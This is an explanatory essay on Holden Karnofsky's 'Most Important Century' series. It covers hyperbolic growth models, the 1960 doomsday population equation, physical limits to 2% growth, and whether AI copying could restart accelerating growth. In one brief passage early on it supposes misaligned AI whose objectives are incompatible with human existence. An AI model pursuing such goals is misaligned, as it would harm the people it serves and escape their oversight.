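# Holden Karnofsky's argument from the history of economic growth in the "Most Important Century" series

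## The series and the idea of hyperbolic growth

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky published a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. He thought this was most likely to happen through advanced AI setting off a burst of economic growth and scientific progress. Part of his case is that the world economy grew faster and faster over thousands of years and cannot keep up even its present rate for very long. *The Most Important Century* collects the posts with a roadmap and appendices.

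Karnofsky was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation and one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for proven ways of helping people in poor countries. Open Philanthropy announced on 18 November 2025 that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hire, which Anthropic had not announced, and noted that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a Member of Technical Staff who works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, he led the development of version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released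 on 24 February 2026. Readers weighing the 2021 argument may want to know that he now works for one of the firms building the technology, although this does not make the argument better or worse.

### What Karnofsky claims

In the roadmap Karnofsky says there is "a good chance" of two things:

1. New technologies will bring about, before the century is over, a world in which "humans as we know them" no longer drive most of what happens. The people living through this transition have the last chance to influence how it goes.
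2. Whatever the main force then is will create highly stable civilizations that populate the whole galaxy for billions of years, and this century's transition could shape all of that. His candidates include digital people (detailed computer simulations of people, which someone could copy and run at different speeds) and misaligned AI (AI with objectives of its own that are incompatible with human existence).

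He calls it "very unclear" whether this would be good. He argues that the century is important because things could go many different ways while people alive now still have some influence.

Karnofsky wrote the posts to put an existing belief on paper. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin and Harris (2021) that Open Philanthropy was already making very large decisions about money and talent based on this hypothesis, yet he had nowhere to send a sceptic who wanted to read the whole case. His colleagues had written technical reports on parts of it, but these were dense and it wasn't obvious how they fitted together. Many of the posts summarise such reports, so anyone who wants to check the mathematics of growth behind the series has to read other people's work.

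In the interview he reduced the argument to three claims. A stable, digital, galaxy-spanning civilization is eventually possible; it could come much sooner than people imagine, because a switch from constant to accelerating growth could compress 100,000 years of progress into ten years or even one; and AI could cause that switch this century. Economic history bears mostly on the second claim. In *The Duplicator*, a post named after a copying machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, Karnofsky describes how the ability to copy human minds could set off an explosion in productivity. In *This Can't Go On*, he argues from the historical record that growth is near its all-time high and too fast to continue for long, so people should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse rather than more of the same. In the post on the burden of proof, he applies this to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful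 enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. He argues that this century already looks special even without a detailed analysis of AI, which is part of why nobody should set the bar of evidence too high for the claim that such AI could arrive in it.

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He wrote that he based these numbers mainly on the "biological anchors" framework, which estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparison with the human brain and other biological yardsticks. The growth record serves to make a date in this century believable once another method has suggested one. He acknowledged that there was no expert consensus for or against his claims, since no field of experts studies the question.

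### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In *The Duplicator* Karnofsky contrasts "constant" with "accelerating" growth. Constant growth is what mathematicians call exponential. Let y be the size of a population or an economy and t the time in years. Growth is exponential when

dy/dt = ay

The left side is the amount added per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, which is a fixed number, a. The doubling time is therefore also fixed, at about 0.69/a. Something that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, however large it already is.

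Accelerating growth could take many forms. The one at issue here is hyperbolic growth:

dy/dt = ay^(1+b), with b above 0

Now the percentage growth rate is ay^b, which rises with y. If b is 1, an economy that has become twice as large also grows at twice the percentage rate. Solving the equation, with y₀ for the size at the start, gives

y^(−b) = y₀^(−b) − abt

The right side falls linearly with time and reaches zero at t = 1/(ab·y₀^b). Because y^(−b) is one divided by a power of y, it reaches zero only if y is infinite. So the curve rises to infinity at a finite date, which anyone can calculate in advance from a, b and the starting size.

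Doubling times show the same thing without algebra. Suppose two quantities each take 100 years to double for the first time, and the second grows hyperbolically with b = 1, so each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Size afterwards (start = 1) | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: total years | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: total years |
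|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 3rd | 8 | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 4th | 16 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 5th | 32 | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 193.75 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 199.8 |

The elapsed time in the exponential column grows without limit. A million doublings take 100 million years, and the quantity is finite at every date along the way. In the hyperbolic case, the doubling times of 100, 50, 25, … years sum to exactly 200, so infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years. With weaker feedback, the curve still reaches infinity, but later. If b = 0.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and the curve reaches infinity after roughly 1,490 years instead of 200.

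Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No population or economy becomes infinite, so the model must fail by that date. Growth might slow down long before then, or it might follow the curve up to enormous rates until something physical stops it.

### The doomsday equation

Karnofsky's growth posts rely on a model of world output by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy as evidence that the world economy has grown in roughly this way. An older, simpler case concerns population rather than the size of the economy, and its date has just passed.

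Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began their 1960 *Science* paper, *Doomsday*, with the exponential equation, in which the growth rate is fertility minus mortality. Researchers who study animal populations usually correct this equation by letting the growth rate fall as numbers rise, since crowded animals compete for food. The corrected equation works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that humans are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger population might then be better at staying alive and growing. The three therefore made the growth rate rise with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k). This gives the hyperbolic equation above with b = 1/k.

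They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

Here τ (tau) is the number of years left until the singularity, which the fit placed at 2026.87. The value of k came out at 0.99, so b is about 1.01, almost the case in the table. At any moment the next doubling takes about half of the time remaining. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time remaining, which looks like a slip, since its own general formula gives 0.50.)

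The curve fit the data well, typically deviating by about 7% over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, with the evidence available to him, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they were in a much better position to predict it because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point.

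That 4% is a little misleading because it measures the extrapolation in calendar years. The formula gives just under five doublings of the population between the year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many in the next 69 years. It also fails when extended into the past. As they pointed out, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far longer than the age of the universe.

Here is what the formula gives for three later dates, next to rounded figures for the real population:

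| Year | Years left (τ) | Formula, billions | Real population, billions | Formula ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

For the first day of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people. There were a little over 8 billion.

The predicted date of Friday, November 13, 2026, was partly a joke. The fit gave 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fit had an error of plus or minus five and a half years, so the stated range ran from about May 2021 to May 2032.

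Friday, 13 November 2026 passed without a singularity. That alone is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the range still has more than five years left. The population figures refute the model. Even with the singularity at the late edge of the range and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020, close to twice the real number.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. But Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the growth rate of the real population had peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper with the equation appeared. The two dates are compatible because the equation's figure for 1960 was already too low. It caught up with the real population only in the mid-1990s, as growth slowed. Some of its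 later accuracy was therefore luck, because its central assumption, that the growth rate keeps rising with population, had stopped holding well before the error showed in the totals.

Hyperbolic population growth ended with the demographic transition, after which richer societies have fewer children instead of more. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families, which is true of the equation but less true of the paper. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted the growth to stop, and estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and to need a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". They listed some suggestions then in circulation, including heavy taxes on families with more than two children. By Shendruk's account, the global birth rate is now roughly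 half what it was in 1960, and it fell without a worldwide control mechanism.

The episode can be read in two ways. A sceptic can say that a hyperbola fitted two millennia of data and was badly wrong within a lifetime, so nobody should trust the next one. Karnofsky's argument requires instead that the acceleration was real, depended on a feedback from prosperity to births, and ended when that feedback did. On this reading, the old curve is not a forecast, and it becomes relevant again only if some technology restores the feedback by another route.

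## Why today's growth rate cannot last, and what that says about this century

Unlike the doomsday curve, constant growth never reaches infinity, so it's easy to assume that the world could keep growing by a few percent a year indefinitely. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that it can't. His case, from August 2021, runs roughly as follows:

1. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for a couple of centuries. This is far faster than in the thousands of years before.
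2. At 2% a year, it would be about 3×10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years.
3. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time.
4. An economy is very unlikely to produce several times today's entire world output for every atom it can use.
5. So growth at today's rate will probably end within about 8,200 years. It could slow down, speed up until it hits the limits, or end in a catastrophe.
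6. So this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, and nobody should treat steady growth as the normal state of the world.

### The arithmetic

An economy growing at 2% a year is 1.02^T times as large after T years, which is about 3.3×10^70 times as large after 8,200 years. To estimate the number of atoms in the Milky Way, Karnofsky takes the highest mass he can find for the galaxy, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun, and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom. Because hydrogen is the lightest atom, the galaxy has at most 5.4×10^69 atoms by this estimate. The economy would then be equivalent to about six of today's world economies per atom.

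Karnofsky chose inputs that favor continued growth. World growth is now above 2%, partly because poor countries are catching up, but he uses 2%, his guess for countries that are already rich. He also counts every atom in the galaxy, although it is about 100,000 light-years across and most of it would be out of reach.

The inputs matter surprisingly little. The time an economy takes to grow by a factor N at a yearly rate g is

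T = ln N / ln(1 + g)

The time depends on N only through its logarithm, so a tenfold error in the number of atoms moves the date by ln 10 / ln 1.02, or about 116 years. The growth rate matters much more, because halving it to 1% roughly doubles the time.

| Assumptions | Years until one of today's world economies per atom |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, 5.4×10^69 atoms | 8,110 |
| 2% growth, ten times as many atoms | 8,220 |
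| 2% growth, solar system only (10^57 atoms) | 6,630 |
| 1% growth, whole galaxy | 16,140 |
| 3% growth, whole galaxy | 5,430 |
| Doubling every year | 232 |
| Doubling every month | 19 |

Karnofsky's figure for the number of atoms in the galaxy is much too high. Most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which contains no atoms. *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the total mass at 1.5 trillion solar masses, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter. That leaves around 1.2×10^68 atoms, about 46 times fewer than Karnofsky allows. Correcting the figure makes the date less than 200 years earlier.

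Karnofsky gives a limit of about 250 years if the economy doubles every year and about 20 years if it doubles every month, rounding up the last two figures in the table. Growth that fast could last a few lifetimes at most.

Karnofsky adapted the calculation from the economist Robin Hanson, who published a version in *Limits to growth* (2009). Hanson assumed that the world economy doubles every 15 years, which would multiply it by 10^200 in ten thousand years (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*). At that rate, it would take about 3,500 years for the economy to match the number of atoms.

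Karnofsky also cites a calculation for energy use, which would reach its limits sooner. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use rises tenfold each century and would equal the Sun's output within 1,400 years. The galaxy has 100 billion stars, so equaling its output would take another eleven tenfold increases, or 1,100 years, and would happen within 2,500 years. Karnofsky says he doesn't know whether the average star is as bright as the Sun, but a tenfold error would shift the date by only a century.

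The physicist Thomas Murphy updated his calculation in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). Starting from today's 18 trillion watts, he finds that energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years. At about the same time, waste heat would raise the planet's surface to the boiling point of water, whatever the source of the energy. So on Earth the energy limit is centuries away rather than millennia. But the economy can grow faster than its energy use, and Murphy estimates that the energy used per dollar of output falls by about 1% a year.

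### Whether value needs matter

The main objection to premise 4 starts from that gap between energy and output. People pay for songs, advice and software as well as steel. If they keep finding better ways to arrange the same atoms, the economy might grow without using more of them. "Economies per atom" is also an odd unit. One commenter on the post divided Jeff Bezos's $200 billion fortune by his 78 organs and got nearly $3 billion per organ, a figure that sounds absurd but has no bearing on what he can earn.

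Karnofsky answered later that month in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He concedes that several world economies per atom are conceivable, and describes how it could happen. Suppose someone discovers an experience so good that the market values it at 10^85 of today's dollars. The world now produces a little under 10^14 dollars' worth of goods and services a year, so this experience would be worth about 10^71 world economies. A human body has about 10^28 atoms, so one person having the experience would be enough to reach several world economies per atom.

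He then asks what it would mean to value anything that much. Someone who cared only about expected value, and who valued their own life at no more than a year of world output, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took the gamble, there would still be about a 90% chance that they all lost. Karnofsky admits that the assumption about risk is "iffy", since people don't weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits this way. The example is mainly meant to show how large the number is.

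His "perfect year" thought experiment depends less on attitudes to risk. He supposes, implausibly, that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. In a perfect year, every second is that good. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, Karnofsky puts the total at 3×10^78 of today's world economies, which growth of 2% a year would reach in about 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those people to have a year about 20 billion times better.

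In this calculation, Karnofsky uses 3×10^8 seconds in a year, but there are about 3.2×10^7. The correct total is about 3.2×10^77 world economies, which 2% growth would reach about 114 years earlier, a little over 9,000 years from now. Correcting the error strengthens his argument very slightly.

None of this shows that 2% growth for 10,000 years is impossible, and Karnofsky says he never meant his argument as a mathematical proof. Sandberg and Manheim's work clarifies what a proof would need. They point out that because nothing travels faster than light, the matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any constant percentage rate. So economic growth must also eventually fall below any such rate, provided the value of a kilogram of matter has some ceiling.

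Even an extremely high ceiling would change little. In one of Sandberg and Manheim's examples, people instantly turn the whole galaxy into about 4×10^40 human beings, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year. Growth of 2% would still overtake that in under 15,000 years. But the laws of physics alone don't set a ceiling anywhere near this low. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the galaxy could store at most about 10^134 bits, enough to write down a number with 3×10^133 digits. After 100,000 years of 2% growth, the economy would be 10^860 times its present size, a number that takes only 861 digits to write. So a critic can claim that value per atom could keep rising for 10,000 years without contradicting any known physical law. But the critic has to believe that minds could experience or want things on that scale, and nothing in human experience suggests they could.

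Murphy also argues for a ceiling by imagining that physical production stops growing when it is half of the economy, while the rest keeps the total growing at 2.3%. The physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be almost free relative to incomes, so one person could buy up the whole supply and raise prices. I find this less convincing than the perfect year, because it assumes that one buyer could corner the market unopposed. A necessity can take up a tiny share of income if it is plentiful and many people sell it.

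Karnofsky also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is valuable about today's output. Officially measured output might keep growing by 2% a year without that being true, and the perfect year would then be no objection to it. He leaves that debate for another time. The possibility is little help to someone who expects people to keep getting richer in a meaningful sense forever, since that is the kind of growth he is arguing against.

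### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

If the present rate has to end, Karnofsky sees three main possibilities:

- **Stagnation:** growth slows until the economy stops getting larger, and people argue over how to divide a fixed amount.
- **Explosion:** growth speeds up, perhaps to a doubling every year or month, and then stops at some physical limit. This would need a technology such as advanced AI or digital people that works like copying human minds.
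- **Collapse:** a catastrophe kills everyone or sets civilization back so far that it never regains today's growth. He takes his candidates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and AI.

Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely of these outcomes, because growth has sped up over the long run, and he cites Roodman's projection of that acceleration. The limit itself doesn't make explosive growth more likely, since a world whose growth slowed to zero over the next 500 years would also stay within it.

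The claim about the 80 fastest-growing centuries comes from the same calculation. If growth at today's rate can last at most another 8,200 years, there can be at most about 82 more centuries of growth this fast. There could be more if the economy repeatedly collapsed and grew back, since each collapse would make room for more growth. Karnofsky says the 20th and 21st centuries are the two fastest so far, so this century should remain among the fastest.

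This century's place in the top 80 or so is extraordinary among the tens of millions of centuries that a civilization lasting billions of years would see, but it may be quite ordinary among the next 82. Someone living in the year 5000, after three more millennia of 2% growth, could make the same argument with a shorter deadline, and would have more reason to think the change was close.

This is the weak point in any argument from the limit on growth to a claim about this century. The philosopher William MacAskill, who doubts that we live at the most important time in history, is sympathetic to the point about growth. But according to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, he takes it to imply only that the most important time may fall within the next few thousand years. Similarly, Sandberg and Manheim think the end of exponential growth could be a turning point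 "of a sort", but their argument gives no reason to think it is imminent.

Karnofsky paraphrases many readers' blunter version of this as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* answers them first on ethical grounds. Karnofsky expects far more people to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, so he wants to know whether anything done now could affect them. He also argues that to an observer as old as life on Earth, two centuries of rapid growth would look like something that had only just begun. He thinks people dismiss strange predictions too quickly because "how things have been for generations" feels more solid than it is.

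I think this is a good reply to the charge that the subject is pointless, but it doesn't mean growth must stop any sooner. The limit does weaken the sceptical argument that the economy has always grown by a few percent a year and so always will, which extends a trend about 200 years old by a factor of forty or more. The claim that this century will bring a large change still needs its own evidence, but that evidence no longer has to outweigh a presumption of steady growth.

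### The odds against any one century

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15–30%. He uses the strangeness of the present to answer the more general objection that this estimate is too high, because there are many centuries and only one can be the most important.

He puts numbers on the objection. Depending on the definition, humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so a randomly chosen one has a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky suggests it might, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

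MacAskill argues for this kind of scepticism in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022). He also argues that people's ability to influence events has been increasing, so later generations will probably have more of it than we do. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen criticises both arguments and says MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous in important ways.

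Karnofsky replies that if billions of years lie ahead, people alive now are among the earliest humans and early choices may shape what follows, so nobody should treat this century as a random draw. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and begun exploring the solar system. He therefore thinks it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilization to get started at some point in the next 100,000 years, or to give this a 10% chance in the next 10,000. Either way, the chance that it starts in any given century is about 1 in 1,000.

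Part of this improvement comes from changing the question. The first calculation concerns the most important century of any kind, while the second concerns the launch of a galactic civilization, which Karnofsky assumes is reasonably likely to happen eventually. Someone who doubts that humans will ever settle the galaxy should put the figure lower.

Karnofsky admits that even a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 is about 100 times lower than his own estimate. It is actually 150 to 300 times lower. To close that gap, the remaining evidence would have to be roughly 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from 1 in 10 million, it would have to be about 2 to 4 million times as likely, so his conclusion depends heavily on accepting his change of starting point.

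Karnofsky lists several further signs that this century is unusual, including two from economic growth. He argues that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that it can't keep growing at its present rate beyond about another 80 centuries. He adds that science has plausibly advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the time before, and that AI research is less than a century old. He doesn't say how much of the gap the growth record closes.

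For a rough estimate, suppose the decisive century has to be one of the fast-growing ones, and that at most about 82 of those remain. Spreading the chance evenly over them gives each about 1.2%, which is twelve times 1 in 1,000. Evidence about AI would then have to raise the probability by a factor of 12 to 25, which seems much easier. The estimate assumes that decisive events happen when growth is fast, which is plausible if the decisive event is a new technology, since new technology drives growth. But *Some initial thoughts* mentions that rapid change makes it harder to plan reliably, so people trying to improve the distant future may have less influence in such periods.

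Another commenter objected that the series tends to conflate the claim that transformative AI is coming this century with the claim that this is the most important century. AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and several more changes of that size could follow before any stable galactic civilization exists. The number of later changes could alter the odds of this being the most important century by a factor of ten or a hundred, while making little difference to what people should do now. The commenter would have preferred Karnofsky to defend the simpler claim that AI will be a very big deal.

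Karnofsky agreed that the claims are different, and he estimates them separately. He gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance by 2100. If it comes, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying these gives about 33% for the first two steps and 17% for all three, close to the ends of his 15–30% range. He defended the stronger title by arguing that AI could speed things up so much that this century would contain as much change as many ordinary ones, including some of those later revolutions. If AI arrives without that acceleration, the commenter's objection still applies.

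## The Duplicator: how copying minds could make growth accelerate again

Karnofsky's reason for expecting AI to bring that acceleration begins with the machine for copying people in *The Duplicator*. A copy starts in the original's current mental and physical state, or an earlier one, and functions normally, whereas an ordinary clone would start as a baby and take years to grow up. People can make as many copies as they like, but each has a noticeable cost.

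Some of the benefit would come from copying people who are hard to replace. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, or take up physics. That would make the economy larger, but growth would keep speeding up only if the copies led to more copies.

### The loop, and how it broke

Economists usually treat output as depending on labor, capital (machines, energy sources and so on) and productivity, meaning how much a given amount of labor and capital produces. People supply labor and also have the ideas that raise productivity. If extra output then leads to extra people, there is a feedback loop, because the extra people have more ideas, which raise output again.

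Karnofsky uses food to illustrate how growth can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find. Two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, which gives eight units, enough for eight people. Those eight people then have one idea each. The easy ideas are gone, so each new idea multiplies the harvest by only 1.5, but together the eight ideas raise it to about 205 units. The harvest grows fourfold in the first round and about 26-fold in the second.

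In the late 19th century, extra output in rich countries began to make people richer instead of more numerous. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, dates the change to about 1880, when the demographic transition began. Davidson and Karnofsky both think this is why growth settled at a roughly constant rate, although economists dispute how well the feedback loop explains the earlier acceleration.

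Copying could repair the link because a copy takes resources and is ready at once, while a child takes years of time and attention to raise. But making it easier to add people isn't enough. Someone also has to want the copies, and people began having fewer children just as they could afford more. Karnofsky mentions people racing to copy themselves in the hope of taking over the population. Employers seem a more likely source of demand. If a worker will produce more than it costs to make one, a firm has a reason to make copies that parents never had for having children.

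### A worked example

A footnote in the post gives an example in which 100 people produce 100 units of resources in a year, and every 10 units let them make one more copy of a person. They also have five new ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. So in the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total.

The rest of the table depends on the assumption that the number of ideas is proportional to population, so 110 people raise productivity by 5.5% and 200 people would raise it by 10%.

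| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Total output if population stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 115.5 | 105 |
| 3 | 122 | 1.11 | 134.6 | 110 |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 122 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 155 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,430 | 198 |
| 20 | 1.3 million | 6,350 | 8 billion | 253 |

Output grows by 15.5% in the first year and by 33% between years 9 and 10. Something outside the model would stop this growth long before year 20.

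The scaling is an assumption, because Karnofsky writes only that the second year brings "another 5% productivity growth", which could mean a fixed 5% every year. In that case, output in year 10 is about 439 instead of 607. Growth still speeds up, because a more productive population can make more copies, but the curve no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. Karnofsky also tried a version in which the population simply grows exponentially, and it ran for about 1,000 years without exceeding the numbers his spreadsheet could handle. He concludes that the population dynamic is what matters.

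### When ideas get harder to find

In real research, ideas get harder to find over time, but the example keeps them as easy to find in year 20 as in year 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growth constant.

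Whether the loop can outrun this depends on three numbers. Suppose output is A·L^α, where L is the number of people and A is productivity. The exponent α is below 1 because everyone shares a fixed amount of land. Suppose also that population grows until people live at subsistence, so that output per person stays the same. Then A·L^(α−1) is constant, and

L ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

Let productivity grow at a percentage rate of c·L^λ·A^(−β). Here λ is how strongly extra people speed up research, and β is how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. Substituting for L gives

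growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates only if the exponent is positive, which means λ/(1−α) must exceed β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ/(1−α) is smaller, growth slows even though the loop is intact.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same condition with different letters. Their α covers everything that investment can produce more of, including AI workers. They take λ/β to be about 0.32, from Bloom's work, so α has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. At 0.6, for example, growth would slow, while at 0.75 it would accelerate. If doubling everything α covers doubled output, α would be 1, and growth would accelerate however quickly ideas got harder to find.

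If population instead grows at a fixed rate n, regardless of output, productivity growth settles at λn/β, the rate at which the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty of research. With λ/β at 0.32 and population growing by 1% a year, productivity grows by about 0.3% a year. Productivity growth falls to zero if population stops growing.

In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky summarises a model of this kind by the economist Charles Jones. Jones attributes only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of recent US growth to population growth. Most of the rest comes from sources that can't keep rising forever, such as education levels. So unless something dramatic changes, growth in this model slows severely. Automating research could prevent the slowdown. In Jones's model, it produces a singularity if it goes far enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

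### From copied people to AI

Nobody knows how to build a Duplicator, so Karnofsky needs a more realistic technology that would have the same effect. Digital people would qualify, but someone would first have to work out how to simulate a human mind. His other candidate is PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which is AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, whether or not it otherwise resembles a person.

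The feedback loop works only if AI can do the work that leads to new ideas and people can turn extra output into extra AI at a cost below the value of what it produces. The AI doesn't need to be conscious or have a personality. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are already accumulable. Human labor was too, until the demographic transition, and AI that could replace workers would make labor accumulable again.

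Consumption is one difference between AI and copied people that does matter. Copied people would buy food and clothes, which count towards world output. If AI consumes nothing that statisticians count, a larger AI workforce would have to raise output by making each human richer, which may be harder than increasing the population. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this objection has some merit, but reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

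They also find that growth could exceed 30% a year without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that running an AI equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 computing prices and a best guess about how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, an economy would need to invest only about 20% of its output to grow this fast. If the brain does ten times as much computation as that guess, such growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

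### The dispute over 30% growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, fast enough for the world economy to double about every 2.6 years. He puts the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time for this to happen this century at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth then follows at more than a third. Multiplying these gives a little over 10% for explosive growth this century. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, although the survey included no information about what advanced AI might do.

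The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks 30% growth is "very unlikely". Davidson had pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it could do so again. Jones objects that the ratio depends on which ancient growth rate one picks. If it was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth look possible. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson concedes that the ratio is fragile, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss 3% growth. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth in advance, but it isn't evidence that such growth is likely.

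Jones's main worry is bottlenecks. When one industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so overall growth depends more and more on whatever is hard to improve. Farming, for example, has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent. The cost of computing has fallen rapidly for decades, but economic growth hasn't accelerated. More self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and an AI might have to wait for someone to build a bigger particle collider before it could test a new theory of physics.

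Jones and Davidson disagree about how much bottlenecks would limit the gains from AI. Jones calculates that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50%, while Davidson gets a fourfold increase. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another; at zero, it can't at all. Davidson uses ⅔. To get Jones's result from the same formula, the elasticity would have to be about 0.37, and Jones says only that he used "the usual bottleneck parameter". His 50% looks low. Davidson's formula keeps workers in their old jobs, but if everyone AI displaced could move to the other half of the tasks, those tasks would have twice as many workers, and output would double even with an elasticity of zero.

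A decade of 30% annual growth seems more plausible to Jones than a century of it. A century at that rate would make people about 250 billion times richer, which he finds practically indistinguishable from a singularity.

### If AI can do almost everything

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky names full automation as the weakest point of his series. AI might do 99% of what scientific progress requires but be unable to run experiments or get regulators to approve them. The remaining 1% could hold back everything else. He adds that the experts whose forecasts he cites may have had slightly less capable AI in mind, which would have a much smaller effect.

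Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula that helps estimate the size of the problem. Let f be the fraction of tasks that AI can't do and σ the elasticity of substitution. If the tasks AI can do become practically free and all the workers move to the ones it can't, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Tasks left to humans | σ = 0 | σ = ⅓ | σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
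| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

So with 99% automation, output could rise a hundredfold even in the worst case. The increase would happen only once, but an economy growing by 30% a year would take almost 18 years to complete it. Explosive growth could therefore last for years even if a few unautomated tasks eventually ended it.

The formula makes two generous assumptions. The first is that AI labor is unlimited, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The second is that adding people speeds up the remaining work, but some of that work involves waiting. A trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years however many doctors work on it. Karnofsky's worry is therefore most serious where the last 1% consists of experiments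 and approvals.

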